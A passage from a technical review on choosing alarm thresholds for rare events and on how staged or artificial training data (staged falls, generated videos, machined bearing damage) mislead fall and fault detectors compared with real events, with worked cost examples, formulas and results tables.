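If missing a fall is 1,000 times as bad as raising a false alarm, an alarm is justified when the probability of a fall is about 0.1%, even though 999 of every 1,000 alarms at that probability would be false. But because falls are rare, the signal must still be 30 times more typical of a fall than of an ordinary movement to reach that probability.

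The truck maker Scania (2016) released data for a competition to detect faults in the system that supplies compressed air to a truck's brakes and gears. It set the cost of a needless workshop check at 10 and of a missed fault at 500, so a check is worthwhile when the probability of a fault is above 10/510, or about 2%. The winning entry gave 542 false alarms and missed nine faults, for a total cost of 9,920. The third-place entry made fewer mistakes, with 398 false alarms and 15 misses, but its total cost was 11,480. The winner beats both of its closest rivals whenever a miss costs more than 24 times as much as a false alarm, so it would still have won if Scania's ratio of 50 had been halved.

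### Changing the number of negatives

Some learning algorithms return only a yes or a no, with the threshold of 0.5 built in. Elkan proved that a developer can move the threshold of such an algorithm by changing the training data. If the algorithm uses the threshold $p_0$ and the costs call for $p^*$, the developer should multiply the number of negatives by

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}\cdot\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}.$$

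When $p_0$ is 0.5, this equals $C_{\text{false}}/C_{\text{miss}}$. Removing nine tenths of the negatives at random multiplies the odds of a fall by ten for every kind of signal. A signal that had odds of one to ten in the original data then has even odds, so the built-in threshold is in the right place. Ling and Sheng describe costs and base rates as interchangeable for this purpose, in that doubling the cost of a miss has the same effect as doubling the proportion of falls.

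At 1,000 to 1, the developer would keep one negative in 1,000 and lose most of the unusual movements that an alarm has to learn to ignore. Giving each negative a smaller weight in training also satisfies the theorem, and it keeps all the negatives.

Elkan advised training on the data as they are, estimating probabilities, and then applying the cost threshold to those probabilities. He did not recommend either method for the algorithms considered in the paper. Changing the class balance has little effect on what standard Bayesian classifiers and decision trees learn, apart from the base rate itself. One exception is the pruning step of some decision trees, which can reduce the whole tree to "no event" when events are rare.

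### Probabilities where data are thinnest

That advice works only if the probabilities are accurate near the threshold, and a high cost ratio puts the threshold where accuracy is hardest to check. Suppose a detector gives 10,000 movements a probability of 0.1%. If that probability is correct, about 10 of them should be falls, but the count could easily range from 4 to 17 by chance. A developer could therefore barely distinguish a true probability of 0.1% from one of 0.05% with this sample, and the right decision at a cost ratio of 1,000 to 1 depends on which is correct.

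*Sequential Certification of Threshold Decisions in Rare-Event Risk Prediction* (Foo and Chang, 2026) shows how good average calibration can hide this problem. Foo and Chang fitted a logistic regression to 300,000 births in the United States, including 1,660 infants who died within a year, to predict such deaths from facts known at birth. On 100,000 births from the following year, the predictions were well calibrated overall (slope 0.965, where 1 is ideal). They then tested which kinds of infant the model could place with confidence above or below a risk of 5%, which is the right threshold if missing a death is 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

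In about 98% of cases, the risk was clearly below the referral threshold. Among the remaining 2%, the only ones a doctor might refer, 41% had an uncertainty interval that included the threshold, so the data did not show which side of it they were on. The intervals were about two and a half times as wide as ordinary 95% intervals because they were designed to hold for 72,000 comparisons at once. Narrower intervals would have settled more cases. Whatever the exact percentage, low-risk infants dominate any average over all births, so the average provides little information about the few infants near the threshold.

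Ling and Sheng describe a way to choose a threshold without accurate probabilities. The developer tries many thresholds on labelled data and keeps the one with the lowest total cost, so the detector only has to rank cases well. However, the choice depends on the few events in the data, and their proportion has to match real use. If events are overrepresented, the total cost will include too few false alarms.

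### Putting a price on a death

Scania could estimate the cost of a workshop visit and of a breakdown. For a fall alarm, someone has to compare a carer's wasted trip with a small chance of a death. Suppose, with invented figures, that a false alarm costs $10 and that one missed fall in 1,000 leads to a death that an alarm would have prevented. If a death is valued at $1 million, it adds an average of $1,000 to the cost of each missed fall, which is 100 times the cost of a false alarm. If it is valued at $10 million, the ratio is 1,000 to 1. The higher value lowers the threshold from 1% to 0.1%, and reasonable people disagree about which value to use.

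Choosing a threshold means weighing missed events against false alarms, even when a miss could mean a death. If a miss is treated as infinitely worse than a false alarm, the threshold is zero and the alarm never stops. *SisFall*, a paper on a dataset of staged falls and everyday movements, describes a test that comes close to this extreme. When the threshold was low enough to catch practically every fall, the weakest detection rule gave false alarms for about seven in ten everyday movements. *SisFall* calls a failure rate of nearly one in two prohibitive, because the wearer would regularly have to press the cancel button.

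The harm from a missed event also varies from case to case. Elkan gives the example of card fraud, where a missed case costs as much as the transaction. A missed fall probably does more harm to someone who lives alone than to someone whose partner is in the next room, so the first person's device should have a lower threshold.

Researchers who can't settle on a cost ratio sometimes compare models over a range of ratios. Decision curve analysis, a common method in medicine, plots a model's benefit at each threshold, weighting false alarms by the cost ratio that the threshold implies. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) cautions that such methods make their own assumptions about costs. Brier curves, for example, keep the sum of the two costs fixed, so raising the cost of a miss lowers the cost of a false alarm. This is hard to justify for falls, since a carer's visit doesn't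 cost less when the wearer becomes frailer.

### False alarms that weaken the next response

The formula assigns the same penalty to the hundredth false alarm as to the first. This is wrong if people gradually stop responding to alarms, which hospital staff call alarm fatigue.

Evidence from tornado warnings is mixed. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* analysed tornadoes in the United States from 1986 to 2004 and found more deaths and injuries in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) studied residents of the southeastern states and found that a county's actual share of false warnings did not predict whether people took protective action. Residents' beliefs about the share were not correlated with the actual figure, which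 may explain this result. A carer who answers every alarm from one device will have a much better idea of how often it is wrong, so this finding may not apply to fall alarms.

Even a small loss of response would raise the right threshold. Suppose a miss costs 1,000 and a false alarm costs 1, but each false alarm also lowers the chance of a response to the wearer's next fall by one percentage point. That adds 1% of 1,000, or 10, to the cost of a false alarm, bringing it to 11, and the right threshold rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. Assigning a higher cost to a miss then lowers the threshold only slightly, because it also raises the cost of every false alarm. With a loss of one percentage point per false alarm, a miss can never cost more than 100 times as much as a false alarm, even if the cost of a miss is in the millions.

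### Limiting one error instead

The Neyman-Pearson approach, named after two statisticians who developed the theory of hypothesis testing, replaces the cost ratio with a limit on one kind of error. A developer who puts missed events first would solve

$$\text{minimise the false positive rate, subject to miss rate}\le\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ might be 5%. The same method can instead limit false alarms and minimise misses. Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, recommends the approach for disease screening, where the errors have unequal costs and some of the harm, such as anxiety and pain, is hard to express as a number. It also gives explicit control over an error rate, which cost-sensitive learning does not, according to the review *Imbalanced classification* (2020).

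A threshold that meets the limit on the available data may not meet it on new data. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 datasets and chose the threshold in each so that the observed error was at most 5%. The true error was above 5% in about half of them, because an observed rate is as likely to be too low as too high. Five-fold cross-validation, which averages the error over five parts of the data, did no better. Huang found that when classifiers learned both the scoring rule and the threshold from the same data, those tuned to a sensitivity of 95% had a lower average sensitivity on new data, because training had picked the rule that looked best on those particular examples.

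Tong and colleagues propose setting aside some examples of the class whose error rate must be limited, scoring them with the trained classifier, and choosing a threshold strict enough that the true error rate would exceed the limit in at most, say, 5% of such attempts. The calculation makes no assumptions about the shape of the data or the quality of the classifier. However, at that failure rate, a 5% error limit requires at least 59 examples that are not used for training and are drawn independently from the same population as future cases.

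They applied the method to forecasts of mass killings by governments, which began in 60 of 6,365 observations. For the best of three classifiers, they suggested that a miss rate of at most 20%, with 90% confidence, was a reasonable aim if political scientists would accept false warnings in up to 40% of the observations in which no mass killing began. At those limits, the classifier would catch 48 of the 60 mass killings and give about 2,500 false warnings, or more than 50 for each one caught. The forecast would be worth having only if missing a mass killing were more than 50 times as bad as a false warning. Choosing a limit therefore still involves judging how much worse a miss is than a false warning, though that judgement is easier to overlook.

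A threshold set by a fixed limit on the miss rate also doesn't adjust to the base rate. It stays the same when falls become rarer, even though the cost formula would then require stronger evidence before an alarm.

The cost formula suits an organisation like Scania, which makes the same decision thousands of times, can price both errors and knows roughly how often faults occur. A Neyman-Pearson limit seems better where a regulator demands a minimum sensitivity, where people can't agree on the costs, or where staff can answer only so many alarms a day. For a fall alarm, limiting false alarms is more practical than limiting missed falls, because ordinary days are easy to record and the developer can check the limit precisely. The limit should be a number of false alarms per day, because a specificity that would be excellent in many fields can still produce too many. Palmerini and colleagues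 found that a specificity of 95.5% meant more than five false alarms an hour.

If falls and ordinary movements overlap too much, no threshold keeps both error rates acceptably low. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (Rava and Gang, 2026) addresses this by leaving some cases undecided and referring them for further assessment. In data on whether defendants would reoffend, a standard Neyman-Pearson classifier kept one error rate near or below 25% but left the other far above it. Allowing undecided cases typically brought both below 25% among the cases that were decided. A fall sensor could similarly ask the wearer about a doubtful movement, as Apple's watch does before it calls for help. This makes a false alarm much less disruptive, but an unconscious person can't answer, so the sensor has to call for help if it gets no response.

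### A cost-sensitive detector on real falls

In *Watch Your Step*, Aderinola, Palmerini and colleagues (2025) chose a threshold by cost and tested it on real falls. They used 145 falls by 41 people from the FARSEEING collection, each in the middle of a 20-minute recording from a sensor on the lower back. They kept nine of these people, and their 21 recordings, out of training. They set the cost of a miss at 2 and a false alarm at 1, and wrote that the right ratio would depend on where the detector was used.

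With those costs, the formula gives a threshold of one third. Aderinola and colleagues instead tried 100 thresholds between 0 and 1 in five-fold cross-validation on the training data, and chose 0.40 because it gave the lowest total cost. It makes sense that the two thresholds differ, because falls made up about a tenth of the training examples, a much larger share than in the continuous recordings, and because the program gave each second the highest score of any window containing it, which raises scores.

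On the 21 test recordings, the default threshold of 0.5 missed two falls. The threshold of 0.40 caught all 21 with one additional false alarm. Sensitivity rose from 90% to 100%, and precision was 84% at both thresholds, after averaging over three training runs. The lower threshold made fewer errors, so it would have been the better choice even if missed falls and false alarms had been weighted equally. The test therefore supports lowering the threshold but provides little evidence about whether a missed fall should count twice as much as a false alarm.

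The sensitivity of 100% is uncertain, because 21 falls are too few to rule out a miss rate of 10%. The scoring was also generous, since it counted a detection up to 30 seconds before the impact as a success. This probably made little difference, because in cross-validation the chosen model detected falls an average of 0.6 seconds after the impact, with little variation.

A precision of 84% with 21 falls caught means about four false alarms over seven hours of recordings, or roughly one every hour and three quarters. Palmerini and colleagues had judged one every two hours to be too many for real use.

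The precision looks high because the test contained a fall every 20 minutes. Someone who wears the sensor for 16 hours a day and falls once in 1,000 days would get about nine false alarms a day, or 9,000 for each fall. If a missed fall is twice as bad as a false alarm, that person would do far better with no detector. The false alarm rate in daily life could be lower, since seven hours around the time of a fall may not be typical. But at the measured rate, this person would benefit only if a missed fall were more than 9,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

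## Staged and real falls: how artificial events mislead a classifier

*Watch Your Step* drew on 145 real falls, far more than most developers can get. Because real falls are so rare, developers usually ask volunteers to fall on purpose. *Enhancing Real-World Fall Detection Using Commodity Devices* (Yasmin, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for smartwatches and phones built this way. Sixteen students aged 23 to 33 performed five kinds of fall onto an air mattress and eight everyday activities, such as washing their hands and sweeping the floor. They did each one five times, which gave 400 falls and 640 other movements.

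### Kinds of artificial event

An artificial event is one that somebody produces on purpose to obtain data. People can stage it, as the students did, or induce it, for instance by unbalancing a volunteer without warning. For machine faults, they can cut damage into a part in a workshop. They can also compute the event with a physics simulation or a program that generates video.

Different methods of producing fall data leave out different features of real falls. An induced fall can still surprise the person, but a staged one cannot. A generated video shows a program's estimate of how a fall looks, without any physical fall having occurred. The ordinary movements in a dataset can be artificial too. Someone sweeping a laboratory floor on request may move differently from someone sweeping a kitchen while distracted.

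### Why a staged test cannot reveal the gap

Write $p_{\text{staged}}(x\mid y=1)$ for the distribution of signals from staged falls and $p_{\text{real}}(x\mid y=1)$ for the distribution from real ones. A detector with score $f$ and threshold $t$ then has two sensitivities:

$$Se_{\text{staged}}=P_{\text{staged}}(f(x)>t\mid y=1),\qquad Se_{\text{real}}=P_{\text{real}}(f(x)>t\mid y=1).$$

The simulation-to-real gap in sensitivity is the sensitivity on staged falls, $Se_{\text{staged}}$, minus the sensitivity on real falls. A test on held-out staged falls measures only $Se_{\text{staged}}$, even with a grouped split. A detector trained on falls staged by students might catch every fall in a town where older people fall exactly as the students did, and none in a town where they slide slowly down walls. Its test score would be the same for both towns because it depends only on the students' data.

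A change in the base rate alone is easier to handle, because sensitivity stays the same and King and Zeng's intercept adjustment corrects the probabilities. When the falls themselves look different, a developer could in principle give each staged fall a weight:

$$Se_{\text{real}}=E_{\text{staged}}\!\left[\mathbf{1}\{f(x)>t\}\,\frac{p_{\text{real}}(x\mid y=1)}{p_{\text{staged}}(x\mid y=1)}\right].$$

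The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the detector raises an alarm and 0 otherwise, and the average is over staged falls. But estimating the weights requires real falls, which the developer lacks. The formula also fails for any kind of real fall that no volunteer performed, because there is no staged example to weight.

A difference between staged and real falls does harm only when it moves a fall to the wrong side of the detector's threshold. If real falls were half as hard as staged ones but still much harder than any ordinary movement, the detector could catch them all.

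The same reasoning applies to ordinary movements, where a mismatch causes false alarms. Eight scripted activities are a small sample of the wrist movements people make in a day. The students' detector did well on recorded data but gave many false alarms when people wore it at home, until the team retrained it on its mistakes. Yasmin and colleagues show that washing one's hands can produce peaks at the wrist about as large as those of a fall.

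### What volunteers do differently

The standard definitions describe a fall as unexpected or involuntary. In *An analytical comparison of datasets of Real-World and simulated falls*, Casilari and Silva (2022) cite the researcher Emma Stack, who argues that nobody can perform an involuntary act and proposes calling staged falls "intentional fall events". How the intention affects the movement matters more than the name.

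Someone who trips at home tries not to fall. They grab a rail, take a quick step, stretch out an arm or bend their knees, any of which can slow or turn the body. Aziz, Klenk and colleagues (2017) point out in *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* that volunteers may do none of this, because they mean to fall and know they will land on a soft mattress. The mattress softens the landing, but it also takes away the fear of dropping fast.

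Volunteers who stage falls are mostly young and fit. The few datasets that include older people usually excuse them from the falls for safety. Staged falls tend to start from standing still in an empty room and go in one direction. In the FARSEEING recordings of real falls, one person caught on a handrail, another held on to a wall before sliding slowly down onto their buttocks, and some were using wheeled walkers.

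Staged and real falls also differ in what happens afterwards. Volunteers in wearable-sensor studies tend to lie completely motionless, while actors in video collections get up at once. Real fallers often do neither. In the part of FARSEEING that Casilari and Silva used, only one of 22 falls ended with the person getting up unaided. A detector that relies on stillness could miss someone struggling to rise, and one trained only on actors who get up at once has had little chance to learn to recognise a long lie.

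Casilari and Silva compared 18 collections of staged falls with two collections of real falls, using 15 summary measures of the two seconds around each impact. The average peak acceleration was 6.6 g in SisFall and 5.8 g in FallAllD, both staged, compared with 4.6 g in the 22 real falls from FARSEEING and 3.5 g in 49 real falls by people with multiple sclerosis. Staged falls also tended to have a longer period of free fall, 0.22 seconds in SisFall compared with 0.14 and 0.08 seconds in the real collections.

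Some of the differences probably come from the equipment. A sensor lying on a table measures 1 g, so the two staged collections with average accelerations of 0.19 g and 0.34 g can't have recorded the same quantity as the others. Sensors with a small range also cut off the peaks of hard impacts, which makes hard falls look softer than they were. In the larger FARSEEING set that Palmerini and colleagues used, 127 of 143 real falls came from sensors that register at most 2 g along each axis.

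The two collections of real falls also differ from each other, on most measures by more than the staged collections do. Falls in the multiple sclerosis group averaged 1.2 acceleration peaks and the FARSEEING falls averaged 3.4, so there may be no typical real fall for a volunteer to imitate.

### Laboratory rules meet real falls

Fall detectors published by 2012 did well on staged falls but worse on real ones. Bagalà and colleagues tested thirteen detection rules on 29 real falls and found an average sensitivity of 57%. For eight of these rules, their designers had reported sensitivities of 76% to 97% on staged falls, with a specificity of 100%. For a ninth, they had reported 100% on both measures. In day-long recordings of three patients, the rules gave between 3 and 85 false alarms.

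The 57% average overstates how well the rules perform, because it includes two whose thresholds Bagalà and colleagues fitted to the same falls used in the test. Without those two, the average is about 49%. Those two rules also gave the most false alarms, including the 85.

One fall detector had an impact threshold of 3.52 g, which its designers chose using staged falls onto crash mats. The threshold had to be lowered to 1.79 g to detect all the real falls, although some of that difference may be because the sensor was worn on the waist instead of the chest in the real falls.

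Other rules failed because they had too many conditions. Several required the person to be lying down about two seconds after the impact, but patients landed on their buttocks or knees, or against a table or a walker. Some required a minimum downward speed, which real falls often didn't reach. Such conditions help suppress false alarms, and staged falls meet them easily, but each one made a rule more likely to miss a real fall.

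Most of these patients had progressive supranuclear palsy, a rare neurological disease, and rules that miss their falls might do better or worse in healthier people.

Commercial devices have had similar trouble. One maker reported a sensitivity of 94% from 59 volunteers, but its device detected one of four real falls in a later trial, which is too few falls to prove much. A nursing home trial of a pendant provides stronger evidence, because the device detected only 17 of 89 falls. Casilari and Silva note that manufacturers don't explain how they validated their products, so nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the failure comes from staged data.

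### Classifiers trained on staged falls

The 2012 rules were simple, and a modern classifier might have done better. Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues (2026) tested this with six methods in *Beyond Simulated Benchmarks*. They trained each method on 465 staged falls from FallAllD, performed by 14 people wearing a waist sensor. With no further training, each method was then tested on staged falls by people who were not in the training data, and on 150 real falls by 54 people from FARSEEING, each real fall again in a 20-minute recording. For comparison, they trained the same methods on FARSEEING and tested them on different people from that collection.

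They summarised the results with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{sensitivity}}{\text{precision}+\text{sensitivity}}=\frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN}.$$

Here $TP$ is the number of falls caught, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of falls missed. A perfect detector scores 1. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and sensitivity, so a detector with a precision of 0.85 and a sensitivity of 0.24 scores 0.37, while their ordinary average is about 0.55. F1 gives equal weight to a missed fall and a false alarm. Like precision, it also depends on how common falls are in the test.

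| Method | F1, staged falls | F1, real falls | Precision, real falls | Sensitivity, real falls | F1 after training on real falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mantis | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.83 |
| MiniRocket | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| QUANT | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| WEASEL | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| MrSQM | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| FallLM | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

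Mantis is a neural network pre-trained on other time series. MiniRocket applies thousands of fixed filters to the signal, and QUANT records how the values are distributed within each interval. The other three turn the signal into strings of symbols.

Mantis, MiniRocket and WEASEL scored highest on staged falls, but their scores dropped to between 0.37 and 0.50 on real ones. They seldom raised false alarms but missed most of the real falls. MiniRocket's sensitivity was 0.99 on staged falls and 0.36 on real ones. If it caught 99% of the real falls that resemble staged ones and none of the others, only about 36% of real falls resemble staged ones closely enough for it to recognise.

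When trained on real falls, the same methods, and QUANT, scored between 0.80 and 0.83. The real training set was also smaller, with roughly 110 to 120 falls compared with 465 staged ones. However, these versions also learned from real ordinary movements, recorded with the same sensors as the test data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of staging the falls. Some of the loss may also come from the difference in sensor range, which was 2 g for many FARSEEING sensors and 8 g for FallAllD's.

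Another possible explanation is that the alarm threshold was too high for the detectors trained on staged falls, and that lowering it would have caught many of the falls they missed. The precision and sensitivity in the table give this some support. They imply roughly 0.16 false alarms an hour for QUANT trained on staged falls and about 0.46 for QUANT trained on real falls. Part of the real-trained version's higher sensitivity therefore came from raising the alarm more readily.

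A cautious threshold is unlikely to explain all the missed falls, though. Palmerini and colleagues trained a different classifier on real FARSEEING falls and tried several thresholds. At 0.11 false alarms an hour, it caught 64% of falls, compared with 48% for QUANT, which was trained on staged falls and had a slightly higher false-alarm rate. The comparison is loose because they scored each fall in a window already placed around the impact, which is easier. In any case, a developer with only staged falls would see a sensitivity near 100% and have no reason to lower the threshold.

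An F1 of 0.8 is still not enough for a usable alarm. In the *costream* study, Aderinola and colleagues trained QUANT on FARSEEING and counted its errors per hour. At the default threshold, it caught 75% of the falls and gave 0.35 false alarms an hour, or between five and six in a 16-hour day. Lowering the threshold to 0.07 raised sensitivity to 94%, but false alarms rose to 3.4 an hour, or about 55 a day. As in *Watch Your Step*, the test data contain a fall every 20 minutes, which inflates the score.

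#### A detector tied to physical impact

FallLM, an experimental model by Aderinola and colleagues, lost much less performance than the other models when tested on real falls instead of staged ones. It takes a three-second window and assigns each second one of five letters according to the level of acceleration. It then labels the peak as low (below 1.8 g), medium (1.8 to 2.5 g) or high (above 2.5 g), and adds another label comparing the peak with the rest of the window. A logistic regression learns which combinations of letters and labels indicate a fall.

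The impact label explains most of the result. Without impact labels, the detector's F1 on real falls was 0.42, because it gave too many false alarms. With twelve narrow impact levels, fitted to the staged data, it was 0.46, because it missed too many falls. With the three broad levels it was 0.67. On staged falls, however, the twelve-level version scored higher than the three-level one, 0.79 against 0.74, so a developer with only staged data would have picked the version that does much worse on real falls.

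FallLM's readable symbols also show what it learned. When it was trained on staged falls, all 20 of its strongest fall patterns included a high impact, while training on real falls produced patterns that included medium impacts too. This fits the missed falls in the other experiments, since a classifier trained only on hard falls has no basis for classifying a soft one as a fall.

FallLM's advantage is easy to overstate. Its score fell by only a tenth partly because it started low, at 0.74. Its lead over QUANT on real falls, 0.67 to 0.62, is within the variation between test groups. After training on real falls, it performed worst of the six models because ordinary vigorous movements also produce medium impacts. Aderinola and colleagues present it as a way to study the problem, not as a detector to deploy.

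#### How much is a real fall worth?

The same study reduced the number of real falls in the training data but kept all the real ordinary movements. With only two falls, FallLM reached an F1 of about 0.35, and its precision depended heavily on which two were used. Mantis reached only about 0.11 because it seldom raised an alarm, though nearly all of its alarms were correct. QUANT and MiniRocket detected isolated falls, and WEASEL and MrSQM detected none.

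Training on the 465 staged falls gave better results than that for every method, so staged data are useful. But most methods came close to their best results with about 28 to 56 real falls, a quarter to a half of the 112 then available for training. For Mantis, MiniRocket, QUANT and WEASEL, a few dozen real falls were therefore more useful for training than 465 staged ones, though, again, the real falls came with real ordinary movements.

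Aderinola and colleagues seem too optimistic in suggesting that effective fall detection may not need large collections of real falls. The scores levelled off at around 0.8 on one collection of high-risk patients, and the remaining errors are the ones that make the alarm impractical. Kinds of falls that the 54 people never had could not affect the result.

### Falls on video

Video detectors show the same gap, and more experiments have tested how to close it. In *OmniFall*, Schneider, Marinov and colleagues (2025) relabelled eight collections of staged videos frame by frame. They also took 818 videos of genuine accidents from an existing collection of mishaps and kept 70% of them for testing. Their main model was a video network with 87 million parameters.

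The network trained on Le2i, a staged collection with nine actors, had an F1 of 100% on Le2i's own test videos but 58.8% on the genuine accidents. A difference in how common falls were in the two tests can't explain the drop, because sensitivity, which doesn't depend on how common falls are, also went from 100% to 56.8%. Le2i was the best of the seven collections tried individually. Networks trained on three of the others scored below 17% on genuine accidents, including one that had scored 94% on its own staged test.

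The next table gives the results for other training data. "Fallen" means recognising a person on the ground after a fall, as distinct from someone who chose to lie down.

| Training data | Fall F1, genuine accidents | Fallen F1, genuine accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Le2i | 58.8% | 33.1% |
| Eight staged collections | 61.2% | 39.4% |
| 12,000 generated videos | 64.2% | 42.3% |
| Staged and generated | 65.6% | 41.0% |
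| Staged, generated and genuine | 76.0% | 53.6% |
| General multimodal models, no fall training | 67.8% and 68.0% | 29.2% and 31.0% |

Pooling all eight staged collections, about 14 hours of video, improved the result by only 2.4 percentage points over Le2i alone, which has less than an hour. Schneider and colleagues instead emphasise the improvement over CMDFall, the largest single collection, which gave 52.3%.

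The generated videos did slightly better. A video-generating program produced five-second clips from written descriptions that varied the person's age and build, the place, the camera angle and the cause of the fall. The program tended to show people smiling as they fell, which the team suppressed by asking for startled or panicked faces. Schneider and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to outdoor scenes, which are common in the accident videos and missing from the staged ones.

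Videos of genuine accidents raised the fall score the most. Adding about 80 of them, a tenth of the 818, to all the other training data raised the score by more than ten points. Adding 12,000 generated videos to the staged ones had raised it by 4.4. Some of the gain from the genuine videos may come from learning their style, such as shaky cameras and sudden cuts, because the training and test clips had the same source.

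The multimodal models in the last row are general-purpose programs that accept both images and text. Schneider and colleagues had two small ones, with 8 billion parameters each, choose a label for each clip. Without special training, they recognised genuine falls slightly better than the network trained on staged and generated video, but they scored only 16% and 39% on Le2i's staged falls. This reverses the usual pattern and suggests that a staged fall can look too unlike a real one for a model trained on other material to recognise it.

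The networks were much worse at recognising people who had already fallen. On one staged collection, they labelled 95% to 97% of these scenes as ordinary lying. In a home, that mistake would leave a long lie (a long period on the floor after a fall) undetected. Staged videos give a network few chances to learn the distinction because the actors stand up straight away, whereas the generated videos were designed to keep people on the ground.

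The accident videos are also an imperfect substitute for footage of older people falling. They show people of many ages, often outdoors, and the team chose clips in which the fall was clearly visible, whereas few older people fall in full view of someone filming. The clips are too short to show how many false alarms a camera would give in a day.

#### Cameras in older people's homes

For *Camera-based fall detection using real-world versus simulated data* (2015), Debard, Mertens and colleagues put cameras in the homes of seven older people for months at a time. They analysed 21 falls by five of the residents, along with the 24 hours before each fall. In staged recordings of one actor, their detector had caught 22 of 25 falls, with five false alarms. With the same settings, it caught four of the 21 real falls. When they adjusted it to catch more falls, it caught 13 but gave an average of 179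 false alarms a day.

Debard and colleagues retrained the classifier on the real recordings, so the failure did not come from training on staged falls and testing on real ones. With so few real falls, scarcity must explain some of it. But the design also had a weakness that the staged videos did not reveal. The program found the person by comparing each frame with a slowly updated picture of the empty room, and then measured the person's outline. This works well in clips of a minute or less. In a real home, someone who sits still for a long time gradually becomes part of the background, and leaves a false shape behind when they stand up. These false shapes contributed to five of the eight misses at the more sensitive setting.

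Furniture or other objects partly or completely hid the person's outline after 14 of the 21 falls. Furniture moved in 14 of the falls, and a walking aid was in use in eight. Other people in the room caused 16% of the false alarms in a sample the team checked. Testing a detector in a tidy room with one actor would not reveal these problems. Two of the five people accounted for 17 of the 21 falls, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about other homes.

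### When staged falls carry over

Detectors trained on staged falls do not always perform poorly on real ones. Aziz and colleagues trained a detector entirely on laboratory falls, and it caught eight of ten real falls. Their volunteers were young, as usual, but they watched clips of real falls and copied them. The team had first studied videos of older people falling in care homes and found that 41% of those falls came from shifting body weight wrongly, 21% from tripping, and smaller shares from bumps, collapses and slips. Nearly half happened while the person was walking.

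Ten volunteers performed seven kinds of fall, five kinds of near miss and eight everyday activities, three times each. In the near misses they lost their balance and recovered. Including these as negatives matters because a stumble often produces high accelerations, and a classifier trained without such examples may label it a fall. The classifier used six numbers, the mean and variance of acceleration along each axis over 2.5 seconds.

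The team tested the detector on about 386 hours of recordings from 19 older people. It gave 10 false alarms in 214 hours at a care home in Canada and 26 in 172 hours among hospital patients in Germany, or 0.05 and 0.15 an hour. That is fewer than most of the detectors above gave, but still about one and a half per 16-hour day, averaged across both groups.

With ten falls, a sensitivity of 80% is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Nine of the falls came from patients with progressive supranuclear palsy, the disease most of Bagalà and colleagues' patients had, and both misses came from one person. The best of the older rules, designed on ordinary staged falls, had caught 24 of 29 real falls, which is practically the same sensitivity. So the test shows that training on laboratory falls can be enough to detect many real ones, but not that copying real falls improved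 detection. The near misses or the simplicity of the six inputs might have mattered more. Finding out would require training one version of the classifier on ordinary staged falls and another on copied falls, then testing both on the same real falls.

The multiple sclerosis study that supplied one of Casilari and Silva's collections of real falls had a stronger result. Its developers refined their detector with the staged falls in SisFall and tuned it on data from four participants. It then detected 50 of 54 real falls by 25 other people, with 0.65 false alarms a day. In Casilari and Silva's comparison, this study's falls looked least like staged ones, with peaks averaging about half of SisFall's. Large average differences evidently don't prevent detection if the detector uses features that both kinds of fall share, or if a little real data is enough to set its thresholds correctly.

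The participants fell about once every 26 days, so even this detector gave about 18 false alarms for each fall it caught.

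## Machine faults: damage made in a workshop and damage from use

Researchers cannot stage a real accidental fall, but they can run a machine part until it wears out. They can then compare artificial damage with damage from wear, using the same test bench and sensors. Most of the evidence concerns rolling bearings, which hold a shaft in place while letting it turn. Railways, aircraft and nuclear plants depend on these bearings. According to *BearingNAS* (2026), worn bearings have historically accounted for about 40–50% of failures in rotating equipment, and a failure can lead to severe losses or even deaths.

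### How a bearing fails

A ball bearing has an inner ring fixed to the shaft, an outer ring fixed to the housing, and balls that roll between them. Repeated loading fatigues the metal until small pieces break out of a ring and leave pits. Debris in the oil can also press dents into the surface. Each time a ball rolls over a pit, it gives the machine a small knock, and the rate of knocking depends on where the pit is. If the shaft turns $f_s$ times a second and the bearing has $N$ balls of diameter $d$, with their centres on a circle of diameter $D$, the rates for simple ball bearings are

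$$f_{\text{outer}}=\frac{N}{2}f_s\left(1-\frac{d}{D}\right),\qquad f_{\text{inner}}=\frac{N}{2}f_s\left(1+\frac{d}{D}\right).$$

A bearing with eight 6.75 mm balls on a 28.55 mm circle, turning 25 times a second, knocks about 76 times a second if the outer ring is damaged and about 124 times if the inner ring is. The knocks make the housing vibrate at much higher frequencies. Envelope analysis, the established method, measures how the strength of this vibration rises and falls in order to detect either knocking rate. Inner-ring damage is harder to recognise because it turns with the shaft, which makes its signal vary during each turn. Damage spread over a large area produces a broad vibration that is hard to separate from noise.

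Vibration sensors cost too much for many small motors. The motor's electric current can be used instead, since the motor's control electronics can already measure it. A damaged bearing elsewhere in the machine slightly changes the torque on the motor, and therefore the current, but the signal is weak by the time it reaches the motor.

### Machined damage and accelerated wear

Recordings of bearing faults are scarce because bearings last a long time and maintenance crews replace damaged ones before they fail (*Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets*, 2026). Bearings that fail in factories are also hard to compare because they come from different machines with different loads. Damaging bearings on purpose avoids both problems.

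For *Condition Monitoring of Bearing Damage in Electromechanical Drive Systems* (2016), Lessmeier, Kimotho and colleagues at Paderborn University damaged 12 bearings in three ways. Spark erosion cut a trench 0.25 mm long and 1–2 mm deep. A drill made holes 0.9–3 mm wide. An electric engraver left rough, shallower patches that looked more like real pitting. The trenches and holes had much sharper edges than damage from wear, and each bearing had only one damaged spot.

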